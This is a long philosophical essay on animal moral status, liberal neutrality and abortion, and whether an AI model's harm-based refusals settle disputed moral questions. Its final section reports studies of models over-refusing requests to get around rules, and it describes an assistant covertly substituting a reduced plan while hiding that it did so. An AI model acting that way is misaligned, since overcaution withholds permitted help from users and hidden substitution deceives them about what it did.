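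The argument from humans with similar capacities applies here too. If moral status rises with mental ability, a baby matters less than its mother and perhaps less than a clever pig. If status depends on species instead, Singer will ask why species matters when race does not. Elizabeth Anderson argues that moral status depends deeply on the relations a creature can have with us. Relationships explain why a father owes more to his own daughter than to a stranger's, but they don't permit him to hurt the stranger's daughter, so it is unclear how they could permit him to hurt a chicken.

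### Painless killing and replacement

If the farmer gave his birds grass, space and a pleasant life, and then killed them without pain or fear, critics could no longer object that the birds suffered. They would have to argue that death itself makes a chicken worse off.

On the counterfactual account that Marquis relied on, killing a chicken harms it because it loses the pleasant months it would otherwise have had. McMahan would discount this loss because so little connects the chicken's present mind to its later one. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, distinguishes self-aware beings, who want to go on living, from merely conscious beings, which have no desires about their future. Killing a merely conscious being painlessly frustrates none of its desires. He argues that if one such animal dies in its sleep and another takes its place, their awareness is no different from that of one animal falling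 asleep and waking up. Singer thinks some animals are probably merely conscious, but that it is hard to say which.

The trouble with this argument is that a future can be good for someone who has no wishes about it. Marquis made that point about a teenager who has no wish to live, and it also holds for babies, who don't make plans. Death is probably a setback for a chicken, though a smaller one than for a person whose life's work is unfinished.

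Some defenders of meat accept this but say that raising a second chicken makes up for killing the first. Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be no pigs. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. It depends on what Singer calls the total view, on which we should increase total happiness, if necessary by creating new beings to enjoy it. On the rival prior-existence view, we should consider only those who exist already or will exist whatever we decide, so the second chicken's happiness can't compensate for the first one's death.

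Singer imagines a practice that the replaceability argument would also permit. Parents have each newborn cloned, with the clone's genes altered so that its mind never develops beyond a baby's. The clones live happily until someone kills them painlessly for their organs, and the proceeds pay for the next generation of clones. A follower of Stephen could say that the clones have a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs. Anyone who finds this appalling but accepts the argument for chickens has to explain the difference without simply pointing to species.

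The prior-existence view also has problems. Singer borrows a case from Parfit in which a woman refuses to wait three months before conceiving, though waiting would have given her a child without a disability. Like the couple who transferred an embryo with a genetic condition, she has made no existing child worse off. Yet she seems to act as badly as a pregnant woman who refuses a harmless pill that would prevent the same disability. To explain what she did wrong, it seems we have to count the child she could have had instead, which is a step towards accepting replaceability.

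Singer tries to avoid the conclusion that self-aware beings are replaceable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to take its place should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answers that creating a desire in order to satisfy it is not always worthwhile; we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He suggests thinking of an unsatisfied preference as a debit, and of satisfying it as merely cancelling that debit. But as Singer points out, everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled, so this view implies that it would have been better if nobody had been born. In a reply to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He maintained only that creating another being with an equally good life does not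 by itself make up for killing one that had preferences about its future.

None of this helps the farmer's case as long as he keeps his birds crowded. Singer thinks the lives of animals in modern factory farms seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. If that is true of these chickens, each new flock lowers total welfare.

### Fish, crustaceans and insects

Most of these arguments assume that the animal can feel. On 19 April 2024, researchers meeting at New York University launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which concerns the capacity for subjective experiences such as pain. Silene's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) reproduces its three claims. The signatories saw "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates,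 including octopuses, crabs and insects. They also said that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect such an animal is irresponsible.

The evidence comes largely from behaviour that is hard to explain as reflex. Robyn Crook let octopuses choose between two chambers, then injected some with acid in the one they preferred. They came to avoid it. When she gave them a local anaesthetic in the other chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses injected with salt water showed neither change. Robert Elwood and a colleague gave shore crabs electric shocks in a dark shelter. Whether a crab later went back in depended on the strength of the shock and the brightness of the light outside, as if it were weighing one discomfort against another. Bumblebees roll small wooden balls for no reward, and do so more when they are relaxed.

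The dispute about fish has mainly concerned anatomy. Fish lack the layered neocortex that scientists associate with higher thought in mammals, and sceptics have argued that they therefore can't consciously feel pain. But *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* cites a European Food Safety Authority panel's finding that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear". Fish under stress also release some of the same hormones as mammals, though an animal might do that without feeling anything. The argument from anatomy is weak in any case, because birds also lack the layered neocortex found in mammals, and few people now conclude that birds feel no pain.

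Opinion about crabs and lobsters has changed a good deal. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a 1984 review by Eisemann and colleagues judged pain highly unlikely in any invertebrate, except possibly octopuses and their relatives. In 2022, the British Parliament recognised crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives as sentient after a review of more than 300 studies. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* describes this history but adds that scientists still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

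Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) presented the Declaration as a new consensus. But The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reported that scientists at the launch argued, at times heatedly, about the evidence and whether to issue a declaration at all. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau argued in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* that the cited experiments show flexible behaviour, which can occur without experience. People with blindsight, for example, can avoid obstacles in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing. Even decapitated insects show some signs of learning. Lau added that some well-known researchers doubt that rodents are conscious, so it was unclear what "wide agreement" the signatories meant.

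Lau is right that none of these experiments is conclusive. But scientists know about blindsight because patients can describe it, which crabs can't do. A standard that only subjects who can talk could meet would also leave us unsure whether newborn babies are conscious. Lau says he would like to believe that birds and other mammals are probably conscious. His argument is much stronger against the claim that animal consciousness has strong support than against the claim that it is a realistic possibility.

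The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami made the opposite criticism of the Declaration. He thinks its idea of consciousness is confused and its only coherent claim, that animals have sensations and can see and hear, is too obvious to need declaring. In his view, this sentience already requires a humane attitude to animals. That seems right about dogs, but it is much less obvious that a fruit fly has sensations that matter to it.

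Better experiments on whether animals feel would not end the dispute, because people also disagree about whether feeling is what counts morally. For Singer, whether an insect has a moral claim on us depends on whether it can suffer. Regan requires more than feeling, and Carruthers would deny a lobster moral standing even if he knew that boiling hurt it. The Jain principle of non-violence towards all living beings, described in *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, protects an insect whether or not it can feel. How cautious to be given these doubts is a separate problem.

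### A shed, a laboratory and a bakery

Suppose two more people write to the assistant. A scientist wants help designing an experiment in which she gives 200 mice a fatal nerve disease, treats half of them with a new drug and kills them all to examine their tissue. A baker wants to get rid of rats. The positions imply the following about whether each person wrongs the animals.

| Position | Broiler shed | Mouse experiment | Rats in a bakery |
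|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | Yes | Not if the expected benefit is large enough | Not if nothing milder works |
| Rights view | Yes | Yes, whatever the benefit | Unclear, since he isn't using them |
| Kant's indirect duties | No, though he may harden himself | No | No |
| Contractualism | No | No | No |
| Degrees of status | Yes, unless the birds count for very little | Probably not | No, unless he is needlessly cruel |

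Singer's and Regan's views lead to different conclusions about the experiment. Suppose it has a one per cent chance of leading to a treatment that saves 10,000 people. On average, that is 100 lives saved for 200 mice used, and a utilitarian would probably approve. These figures are invented, and many real experiments have much smaller expected benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's ranking would rule out painful tests of new cosmetics, for example, because shoppers already have plenty to choose from. A utilitarian who approves of the mouse experiment must also be willing to consider a similar one on a human being with no greater capacities than a mouse. Most people are unwilling to consider that, which suggests that they don't fully accept equal consideration. Laws on animal research typically allow such experiments under conditions, so they don't follow Regan's view either.

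The scientist might try to avoid the problem by using a different species. *Postscript to Invertebrate Welfare* criticizes the way people sometimes take the principle of replacing animals in research to mean replacing mammals with "unimportant invertebrates". Replacing mice with fruit flies may well be an improvement, but replacing them with octopuses may not be, given Crook's results.

The baker's case is different because Regan mainly objects to treating animals as resources, and the baker has no use for the rats. They resemble the innocent threats in the debate about abortion, since they endanger his customers' health without meaning to. Even someone who believes that rats have rights might let him kill them if he had no other way to keep disease out of the bread. If he could block the holes in the wall instead, his interest in killing them would be replaceable, and a poison that takes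 days to work would be hard to defend. Carruthers would say that the baker does not wrong the rats in either case, just as he accepts that the state may have a dangerous dog put down. If the pests were cockroaches, it would also be uncertain whether they can feel.

### Who answers for harm to animals

In practice, societies look for someone to blame much more readily when the victims are human. Matti Häyry's *Causation, Responsibility, and Harm* (2020) describes the questions that law and morality raise when people come to harm. We ask who had a duty of care, whether anyone was negligent, whether the harm would have happened but for someone's conduct (the "but for" rule), and whether that person intended the harm or merely foresaw it (the doctrine of double effect). Häyry argues that we don't readily ask any of these questions when animals come to harm.

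Suppose the ventilation fails one night in a hospital ward and in a farmer's animal shed, and there are deaths in both. Investigators at the hospital would want to know who should have checked the fans, while the first question about the shed might well be whether the farmer was insured. The "but for" rule applies equally well to both cases because it tests whether the deaths would have happened without the failure. The cases differ in whether anyone owed the dead a duty of care.

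Häyry thinks philosophers are partly responsible for this indifference to animals. In the 1980s they argued about animals in simple terms such as suffering and sentience. Many then moved on to rival theories of political justice, each defensible on its own assumptions and most of them about humans. This explanation may fit academic philosophy well, but it is less convincing about the law, since Britain extended its recognition of sentience to crabs and octopuses in 2022. Comparing harm to animals with harm to humans also can't establish that the indifference is a mistake, because Carruthers would say that societies treat the two differently because only humans have moral standing.

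### Who counts as a third party

Suppose an assistant follows a rule to help users unless doing so would harm a third party. If "third party" means "person", the chickens, the mice and the rats can't be victims, however much they suffer. The assistant can then help the farmer, the scientist and the baker without considering what Singer or Regan wrote, and it reaches Carruthers's conclusion about harm without using his argument. Whoever wrote the rule may not have intended this, and may have been thinking only of ordinary harms to people, such as injuring a neighbour or emptying someone's bank account.

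This reading is awkward in the case of a fourth user, who wants to know how to cause his cat as much pain as possible without anyone finding out. Almost everyone would want the assistant to refuse, but a boundary that protects only people gives it no clear reason to, since the cat is the user's property and nobody else will be upset. Its developers could add a separate rule against cruelty, as Carruthers would recommend, but the assistant would then be refusing for a reason other than harm to a third party. If it refuses because of what would happen to the cat, it is counting an animal as a third party and needs a reason not to count the chickens too.

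Counting every sentient animal as a third party would also have large consequences. Under a strict boundary, where any finding of harm rules out help, an assistant that accepted Singer's view of factory farms would have to refuse to help the farmer, and perhaps also a cook who wants a recipe for the meat. A developer could read "third party" more narrowly, to include cats but not chickens. Both animals can suffer, though, so the developer would need a reason for the distinction beyond the term itself.

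## Whether a neutral rule can leave a being's status open

A developer might hope to avoid giving such a reason by writing a rule that takes no view of which beings matter. Political philosophers have spent decades looking for a similar rule for states and have tested their proposals most thoroughly on abortion.

An essay in The New York Review of Books calls liberal neutrality, the view that institutions should not act on contested judgements about how to live, a second-order principle. It concerns which beliefs may justify the use of state power, not which beliefs are true. But "neutral" can mean several things. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is not neutral in its effects, because it burdens Sikhs who wear turbans more than other riders. The reason for it is neutral, since people of every faith want to avoid head injuries. Legislators can also treat Sikhs as equals by giving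 their objection the same hearing as anyone else's, whatever they then decide. Most of the debate about abortion concerns neutral reasons.

### Rawls and public reason

John Rawls gave the most influential account of neutral reasons. He thought that free people will always disagree about religion, philosophy and morality, even when they reason well. He called their broad outlooks, including secular ones, comprehensive doctrines. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) asked what reasons such people can fairly give one another for laws that bind them all.

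Rawls's answer was public reason. On basic political questions, citizens should argue from political values that all reasonable citizens can share, such as freedom and equality, and should believe that others could reasonably accept their reasons. His example is Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could expect him to accept the reason as a free and equal citizen. Rawls meant public reason as a moral duty, not a legal one, and he didn't apply it to what people say in churches or in the media.

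Rawls used abortion as an illustration. In a footnote to *Political Liberalism* (1993), he named three relevant political values: due respect for human life, the ordered reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women. He believed that any reasonable balance of the three gives a woman "a duly qualified right" to end her pregnancy in the first trimester, because at that stage the equality of women overrides the other values. Robbie Arrell's *Public Reason and Abortion* (2019) recounts the angry response, which Rawls had partly provoked by suggesting that it could be "cruel and oppressive" to deny the right except in cases of rape or incest.

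Critics accused Rawls of assuming an answer to the question he had promised to leave open. Shaw (2011), in *Justice and the Fetus*, points out that we don't weigh adults' lives against other political values when we prohibit murder. Anyone who thinks a fetus is a person will refuse to weigh its life that way too. By weighing it at all, Rawls was treating the fetus as less than a person. Shaw argues only that Rawls relied on a moral view he had not defended, and does not argue against abortion.

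Rawls later wrote that the footnote expressed his opinion and that "an opinion is not an argument". He added that opponents need not have abortions themselves and can accept the right as legitimate law without resisting it by force. Shaw replies that this would sound ludicrous if we replaced "abortion" with "homicide". Being free to abstain will not reassure someone who believes that the law permits child murder.

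For a fuller argument, Rawls referred readers to a 1995 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson argued that neither side has conclusively shown whether a fertilised egg has a right to life, and that in such a stalemate the side that wants to use force must give way. Friberg-Fernros (2010), in *Abortion and the Limits of Political Liberalism*, objects that treating the question as unresolved is itself a position on the fetus's status, since many people on each side think the matter is settled. Thomson's argument also counts only the force the law would use against the woman, while her opponents see abortion itself as force against a person. Her earlier violinist case does set the fetus's status aside, but Friberg-Fernros thinks any law based on it would still depend on contested views about whether killing is worse than letting die.

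### Dworkin on the sacredness of life

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued that people who quarrel about early abortion really disagree about how to respect the sacredness of human life, although they think they disagree about whether the fetus has a right to life. McKinnon explains in *Issues in Political Theory* that Dworkin thought people who saw this would agree to tolerate early abortions under the general right to freedom of conscience and religion. On his view, a state may use force to protect people's rights, but it may not burden a woman so heavily for the sake of a contested and essentially religious value.

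Cécile Laborde's *Abortion, Marriage and Cognate Problems* (2018) summarises two of Dworkin's supporting arguments and Matthew Kramer's replies in *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017). Dworkin noticed that many opponents of abortion allow it after rape. He thought this incoherent if they believe in a right to life, since the fetus has done nothing to lose that right. Kramer answers that the violinist case shows how the exception can be coherent. Dworkin also argued that fetuses have no interests of their own and therefore no rights. Kramer conceives of interests more broadly, and he denies that every right has to protect an interest of the victim.

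Dworkin's account probably fits many people with moderate views, who find an early abortion sad without believing that it kills someone. It doesn't fit Finnis or Lee, who argue that embryos have rights. A state that told them their real concern was sacredness would be wrong about what they believe. The account also doesn't avoid the question of status, because the view that an early fetus has no interests or rights is much closer to what defenders of abortion say than to what its opponents say.

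### Setting the question aside

Michael Sandel argues that the state can't set aside the question of a fetus's moral status without presupposing an answer. If a fetus were morally equivalent to a child, protecting its life would matter more than the woman's right to choose, important though that right is. So a state that leaves the choice to her must assume that the fetus is not equivalent to a child. Rose's *Abortion and Public Reason* quotes a partial concession from Thomas Nagel, who defends liberal neutrality. Nagel grants that equal respect for one's fellow citizens may not persuade someone convinced that abortion is as bad as killing a child. In that case, the liberal argument has "reached its limit with him".

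According to First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason*, Sandel also complains that Rawls would let Catholics discuss the status of the fetus in church but not in a campaign or a legislature. This slightly overstates the restriction, since Rawls allowed people to bring their comprehensive doctrines into political debate as long as they also offered sufficient public reasons in due course. But a person whose whole case is that a fetus is a child may have no other reasons to offer.

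Sandel concludes more broadly that tolerance presupposes a vision of the common good, as Noema's *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State* (2026) recalls. The abortion example supports only the narrower claim that a state needs some view about who counts. A state could have such a view without adopting any view about how those people should live.

Kent Greenawalt's *Religious Convictions and Political Choice* (1988) uses the term borderlines of status for disputes about which beings count morally, and how much. Political values can't settle these disputes because those values apply to persons, and we have to know who the persons are before we can apply them. Two legislators could agree that the law must treat all persons as free and equal and still vote differently on an abortion bill.

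### Unreasonable opponents, toleration and compromise

Laborde considers Kramer's version of this criticism the most sustained. Kramer examines three ways a neutral liberal might defend a law that permits abortion.

Kramer argues that many opponents of abortion, such as Lee, use no religious premises, so a liberal can't call them unreasonable for depending on religion. George and Wolfe, in *Natural Law and Public Reason*, make a case similar to Lee's from the continuity of the human organism. We can reject this argument, but not on the ground that it appeals to revelation.

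If it is reasonable to think that fetuses are persons, an appeal to toleration also cannot justify a law permitting abortion to people who hold that view. The appeal assumes that citizens should not impose views that others have good reason to reject. But nobody thinks we should tolerate the killing of innocent people, so those who reasonably think that fetuses are persons can also reasonably refuse to tolerate abortion.

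The last defence is compromise. Stephen Macedo describes abortion as a fairly close call between two well-reasoned positions and recommends a middle ground. Jonathan Quong writes that only "unreasonable fanatics" would fail to give proper weight to one of the values at stake. Kramer replies, much as Shaw does to Rawls, that we don't compromise over whether anyone may murder people who have already been born, so those who think fetuses are persons have no reason to compromise over killing fetuses either.

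George and Wolfe argue this by comparing the dispute over abortion with the one over slavery. In the 1850s, Stephen Douglas proposed to let individual states and territories decide whether to allow slavery. Macedo denies that slavery called for such a compromise, because the arguments for slavery were too weak. George and Wolfe reply that many otherwise decent Americans found those arguments convincing, just as many decent people now accept arguments for abortion that George and Wolfe consider deeply misguided. Their comparison shows that we have to judge the arguments on each side to tell whether a dispute deserves a compromise, and neutrality was supposed to let the state avoid that judgement. The comparison doesn't show that abortion is like slavery.

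The middle is also hard to locate. George and Wolfe suggest prohibiting abortion while helping pregnant women and making adoption easier, and they admit that this is the pro-life movement's position. People may still have practical reasons to compromise. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, observes that someone who can't get everything she wants has such a reason even if her opponents are being unreasonable. What she should settle for then depends on how powerful her opponents are, not on what would be neutral.

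Kramer's argument doesn't favour a ban, because someone who reasonably believes that an early fetus is not a person can't be expected to accept a law that forces her to carry it to term. If each side's view is reasonable, the state can't justify either banning or permitting abortion to everyone. Kramer does not dispute the liberal position on abortion, but he thinks liberals have to defend it by arguing about the status of the fetus. If they could show that fetuses are not persons, their opponents would have no good reason to reject a law permitting abortion, and the law would be neutral among the remaining reasonable views.

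Laborde doubts that anyone can show disagreement about fetuses to be unreasonable. Philosophers would have to establish that fetuses are not persons as firmly as we now know that enslaved people were persons. No argument about embryos, on either side, comes close to that standard. *Reasonable Disagreement and the Neutralist Dilemma* describes the resulting dilemma. If only one of two policies is reasonable, the state should enact only that one, but the disagreement about the policies may itself be reasonable.

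### How silence becomes permission

The critics so far all think that public reason gives no answer about abortion, or that Rawls could reach one only by smuggling in a view of the fetus. Jeremy Williams (2016), in *Public Reason and Prenatal Moral Status*, argues that it gives a clear answer, and one that very few people would accept. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In public reason, citizens may appeal only to values that all reasonable citizens share.
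2. Rawls defines reasonable citizens by four commitments: to the freedom of persons, to their equality, to fair cooperation among them, and to public reason itself.
3. Persons, in this political sense, are people who can take part in social cooperation. Someone could accept all four commitments and still think that nothing but persons deserves respect.
4. Respect for human life in general is therefore not a shared political value, although Rawls listed it as one, and claims about the fetus's moral status must receive no weight.
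5. A woman's interest in controlling her body does receive weight, and nothing on the fetus's behalf counts against it.

The result is a right to abortion with little or no restriction until birth. Citizens who follow public reason don't deny that the fetus matters, just as they can refuse to discuss whether God has commanded a policy without denying that he has. But giving a being no weight has the same practical effect as assuming that it has no moral status. Even a trivial reason would be enough to justify an abortion, so the law could not require a weightier reason at 36 weeks than at six. Williams doesn't recommend this policy, and he thinks that leading to it counts against Rawls's theory.

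Newborn babies can't take part in social cooperation either, but Rawls could include them. He wrote that we enter society "only by birth", so a person can be someone who has been born and will later become a full citizen. Williams accepts this reasoning for babies but thinks it can't be extended to fetuses. If reasonable citizens had to regard fetuses as persons, anyone who denied that fetuses are persons would be unreasonable by definition. Rawls could instead add respect for human life to the list of shared values, but that would exclude committed liberals who don't hold that value.

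A follower of Rawls might look for reasons to limit abortion that don't depend on the fetus. Williams considers several and finds them weak. Society's need for new members counts as much against contraception as against abortion. The claim that abortion breeds a general disregard for life lacks evidence. Restricting abortion to prevent unrest would reward people for threatening it. Concern for living women or disabled people might justify banning some abortions that select for sex or against disability, and concern for fathers might justify giving them a say. None of these reasons addresses what troubles people about late abortion. Many of those people would rather have no limit than let a man veto his partner's decision.

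The same reasoning applies to animals, which aren't persons in the political sense either. Rawls seems to have accepted that political values alone would leave animals entirely subject to our "use and wont". He avoided that result by letting citizens vote according to their deeper moral convictions about animals, since he did not count the treatment of animals as a basic political question. Quong and Micah Schwartzman think he should have applied public reason to every law. If they are right, legislators could protect the farmer's chickens only to the extent that doing so benefited people.

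At the other end of life, leaving a being's status open does not settle who has died. Rawls wrote that we leave society only by death, so his followers need a way to tell when someone has died. Williams (2017), in *Death and Consensus Liberalism*, considers patients whose brains have permanently stopped working while machines keep their hearts beating. By the traditional test of heartbeat and breathing, they are alive. Most legal systems that recognise brain death would count them as dead, and some philosophers would also count as dead patients who can breathe unaided but have permanently lost the capacity for consciousness. Choosing among these tests appears to require a view about whether each of us is fundamentally an organism or a mind, which is the kind of question public reason excludes. Williams concludes that officials would have to choose arbitrarily.

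Leaving a being's status open therefore favours one side in some cases but not others. It does so for a fetus, because the woman's claims remain once the fetus's claims are set aside. Williams's argument is more useful than the general complaint that neutrality is impossible, because it explains how a rule can decide against the fetus without denying anything about it.

### Drawing the line at viability

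Arrell accepts much of this argument but rejects the claim that political personhood has to begin at birth. He compares a baby born at 22 weeks, who survives in intensive care, with a 23-week fetus still in the womb. Williams's line protects only the younger one. Arrell finds this arbitrary and proposes that political personhood begins at viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb.

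Arrell thinks liberal citizens already accept something like this. When Irish voters repealed their constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, the government proposed to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and the public did not want it allowed until birth. Most liberal democracies that permit abortion on request restrict it after viability. Arrell concludes that respect for human life is a shared political value when applied to late fetuses, but that reasonable people disagree about early ones. On his view, women's equality therefore prevails before viability, and Rawls was more or less right.

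Arrell grants that viability is morally arbitrary but doesn't think this matters, because citizens can agree on whom the law should protect without agreeing on when someone begins to matter morally. Everyone agrees that the law should protect eleven-year-olds, for example, though they have different theories about why. But people agree less about late fetuses. Friberg-Fernros lists Canada among the few countries with no time limit on abortion, and hardly anyone would call Canadians illiberal for that.

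Arrell's defence also contains a tension. He says that if doctors could one day keep a first-trimester fetus alive outside the womb, citizens would not have to move the legal limit, because the limit depends on what they can all accept. But his comparison with the premature baby would then apply to a fetus of 12 weeks just as it now applies to one of 23. Either the limit depends on that comparison and moves with medical technology, or it depends on agreement and the comparison does little to justify it.

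Even if Arrell is right, he has answered only part of Williams's objection. His proposal avoids a right to abortion until birth, but it treats early fetuses exactly as Williams says public reason treats all fetuses. Because people disagree about their status, they are left out of consideration and the woman's claims decide the matter, so someone who believes that rights begin at conception would see no difference in the treatment of early fetuses.

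### Marriage, churches and sex work

Laborde thinks the problem extends beyond disputes about living beings. People can agree that everyone involved is a person and still disagree about what kind of relationship or practice the law deals with. She calls their rival accounts social ontologies.

Her main example is same-sex marriage. Many liberals think it follows directly from equality, since gay people are citizens like any others. But a conservative Catholic can say he accepts equality and disputes only what marriage is. If marriage exists for natural reproduction, a same-sex couple is not in the same position as a man and a woman. Liberals have a good reply, since the Catholic Church marries infertile couples. But they also need their own account of marriage, usually as a long-term loving relationship, and this too is open to dispute. Why should the state recognise a couple in love but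 not two devoted friends, or three people who live together? Some philosophers conclude that a neutral state should stop recognising marriage altogether.

Laborde finds the same pattern when American churches claim exemption from employment law in choosing their ministers. Liberals may agree that the state should leave religious matters to churches, but somebody has to decide whether an organist or a schoolteacher does religious work. Churches often define religious work much more broadly than their critics do.

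The extension partly fits sex work. A defender and a critic may both want to protect workers and promote women's equality. The defender sees a service and wants labour law to apply to it, while the critic sees abuse and wants the police to stop it. They can't work out which it is from the values they share. Even a state that legalises the trade has to take some view of it. If the state treated brothel work like any other job, officials could stop an unemployed woman's benefits for turning it down, and almost nobody would accept that.

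But sex work is easier for a neutral state than abortion. Everyone agrees that the woman who sells sex is a person, so her freedom and equality count. Much of the case against the trade also fits within public reason. MacKinnon's claim that most women are forced into it is about freedom, Satz's concern about women's standing is about equality, and evidence bears on both.

A neutral rule excludes Settegast's argument that selling sex gives it the wrong place in a person's life, because the argument depends on a contested view of what is good. Williams argues that public reason has to stay neutral between theories of well-being, including preference and objective-list theories. Such neutrality also excludes the opposite claim, that a woman must be better off selling sex because she is getting what she wants. Her defenders don't need that claim, because they can say that whether or not the work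 is good for her, a competent adult may decide for herself. Defenders of abortion say something similar about the pregnant woman, but their opponents deny that the decision concerns only her.

Marriage differs from both, because a state that can't find a neutral definition could leave marriage to churches and private agreements. It can't avoid the dispute over abortion in the same way, because repealing all its laws on the subject would make abortion legal.

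### What remains of neutrality

Neutral effects are not a realistic aim, because any abortion law makes some convictions easier to live by than others. A permissive law leaves opponents free not to have abortions, but it denies them what they mainly want, which is protection for fetuses.

Where people agree about who counts, a state can still give neutral reasons for its laws. It can explain to Catholics, Calvinists and atheists why it won't burn any of them for their beliefs, and it can explain much of its policy on sex work in the same way. When a being's moral status is disputed, however, legislators have to rely on some contested view about who counts, whether or not they state it. Friberg-Fernros responds by treating Rawls's duty to avoid contested doctrines as an aim, so that legislators who can't avoid relying on a disputed belief should choose the least disputable one available. This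 is sensible advice as long as nobody mistakes wide acceptance for proof. In 1750, many Europeans would have thought it hardly disputable that enslaved Africans counted for less.

States can still treat people who disagree as equals by giving both sides the vote, letting opponents of abortion argue in any forum that a fetus is a child, and excusing doctors who believe that abortion is killing from performing it. Laborde wants liberals to admit that their laws depend on commitments that others may reasonably reject, and to settle such questions by democratic procedure. A fair vote can give the losers a reason to obey the law without showing that they were wrong. But fetuses and chickens have no vote, so if they matter, a procedure that treats every citizen equally can still wrong them.

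## Whether an assistant settles the dispute by helping or refusing

An assistant can no more avoid the dispute over abortion than a state can, since it has to do something when the patient asks for help finding a clinic. Set out in steps, the charge of settling by fiat runs as follows:

1. An assistant with a harm boundary has to sort requests by whether helping would harm someone.
2. When the victim is disputed, every way of sorting a request presupposes an answer to the status question, the setback question or the wrong question.
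3. Helping, refusing, and helping with a warning each presuppose such an answer.
4. An assistant that acts on one answer for a very large number of users settles the question for them.

If all four premises are true, whoever draws the boundary decides a moral controversy for the public without having argued for the decision.

### Sorting requests by harm

Premise 1 is true of any assistant that really follows a harm boundary, because following one means sorting requests by harm. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls for a similar procedure in moral alignment generally, one for "distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm". An assistant can sort requests without deliberating. If it books every abortion appointment without comment, it has classified them all as harmless.

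It is less clear that real assistants sort requests this way. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) concludes that harm is the dominant part of a model's internal representation of morality in affecting its refusals. But when the researchers removed the harm component, the rest still affected refusals about half as much as the whole had, an effect near the limit of what their method can detect. The result is decent evidence that harm matters, but only weak evidence that nothing else does. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models declined 75% of requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, even when the model discussed what was wrong with the rule. Those models seem to have been reacting to rule-breaking rather than to a victim.

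Premise 2 is true, but helping presupposes less than the premise suggests. As the positions on abortion showed, refusing the patient on grounds of harm presupposes a yes to all three questions, while helping her presupposes only that at least one answer is no. Helping therefore assumes less, though Lee would still say that what it assumes is false. Helping the farmer is compatible with thinking that chickens matter a great deal, but not with Regan's view that farming wrongs them. Helping the woman with her advertisement implies either that selling sex does not make her worse off or that nobody wrongs her because she consents. Many critics of the trade could accept that, but MacKinnon could not.

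Under a strict harm boundary, harm is the only ground for refusing, so a refusal implies that someone would get hurt. This answers the objection to premise 3 that a refusal can have nothing to do with harm, as when a developer simply fears bad publicity.

Whether a warning takes a side depends on its subject. An assistant that reminds the woman to check a new client's number, or tells the farmer that crowded birds die in hot weather, serves the user's own aims and takes no side. Telling the patient that many people regard an embryo as a person is different. If the embryo is a victim in the full sense, the warning is far too little, because helping would be like helping with a murder. If the embryo has no moral status at all, the warning is as unnecessary as one given to a gardener digging up thistles. The warning makes most sense if there may be a victim but the possibility is not serious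 enough to withhold help. That view may be correct, but it is also an answer to the disputed question.

An assistant can also respond less honestly, by silently reinterpreting a request as a harmless one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) notes this possibility in its study of how 16 language models fail to comply with requests. If the farmer asks for a plan for 20,000 birds and gets one that works only for 12,000, the assistant has acted on a view about chickens and hidden it from him. An open refusal would be better, because he could at least dispute it.

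### Leaving the choice to the user

A defender of the boundary can reply that an assistant may help because the decision is the user's, without taking a view on whether there is a victim. A hotel receptionist who calls a guest a taxi to a clinic isn't saying that embryos don't matter. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* gives the example of a marriage therapist who has probably taken sides in private but sets her view aside to do her job.

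The rejoinder is that nobody defers to a choice once they admit that it has a victim. If the therapist learned that the couple were arguing about how hard to beat their son, she would stop looking for a compromise. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) reports interviews with models altered to no longer refuse requests. In one hypothetical scenario, a model said that it supported the user's plan and also "the victim's right to safety". Supporting the plan out of respect for the user's autonomy is absurd when the model admits that the plan has a victim. So an assistant that would defer to the patient but not to that user must already be treating the two cases differently. Kramer's objection to tolerating abortion has the same form.

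This rejoinder is correct about admitted victims but moves too quickly to disputed ones. Someone can be unsure whether embryos count and still think that, while people disagree, the woman whose body is involved should decide. That position leaves open whether there is a victim. It presupposes that the possibility of one is not enough to take the decision away from her, which Lee would also reject. An assistant that defers to the user therefore answers the question of who should decide instead of the question about the embryo. AI and Faith, a religious ethics group, makes the related argument that the moral advice of supposedly neutral assistants always draws on some tradition, such as the liberal one of "rights, autonomy, and consent".

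The appeal to choice is more convincing when the user has a stronger claim to make the choice. The woman who sells sex has a very strong claim, because she is the alleged victim. The patient has a claim because the pregnancy is in her body, which gives her a say that nobody else has, even if the embryo matters. The farmer's claim is much weaker, because he stands to make money from the decision and his authority over the chickens comes from owning them. Regan disputes whether anyone may own chickens for that purpose, so saying "it's his decision" assumes what the farmer's defenders need to show.

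### Asserting, acting and preventing

Even if an assistant takes a side whenever it acts, it may not settle anything for its users, as premise 4 claims. "Settling" a question can mean three things:

- asserting an answer, as when an assistant tells the patient that an embryo is not a person;
- acting on an answer, as when it books her appointment;
- preventing others from acting on theirs, as when a state sends police to close the clinic.

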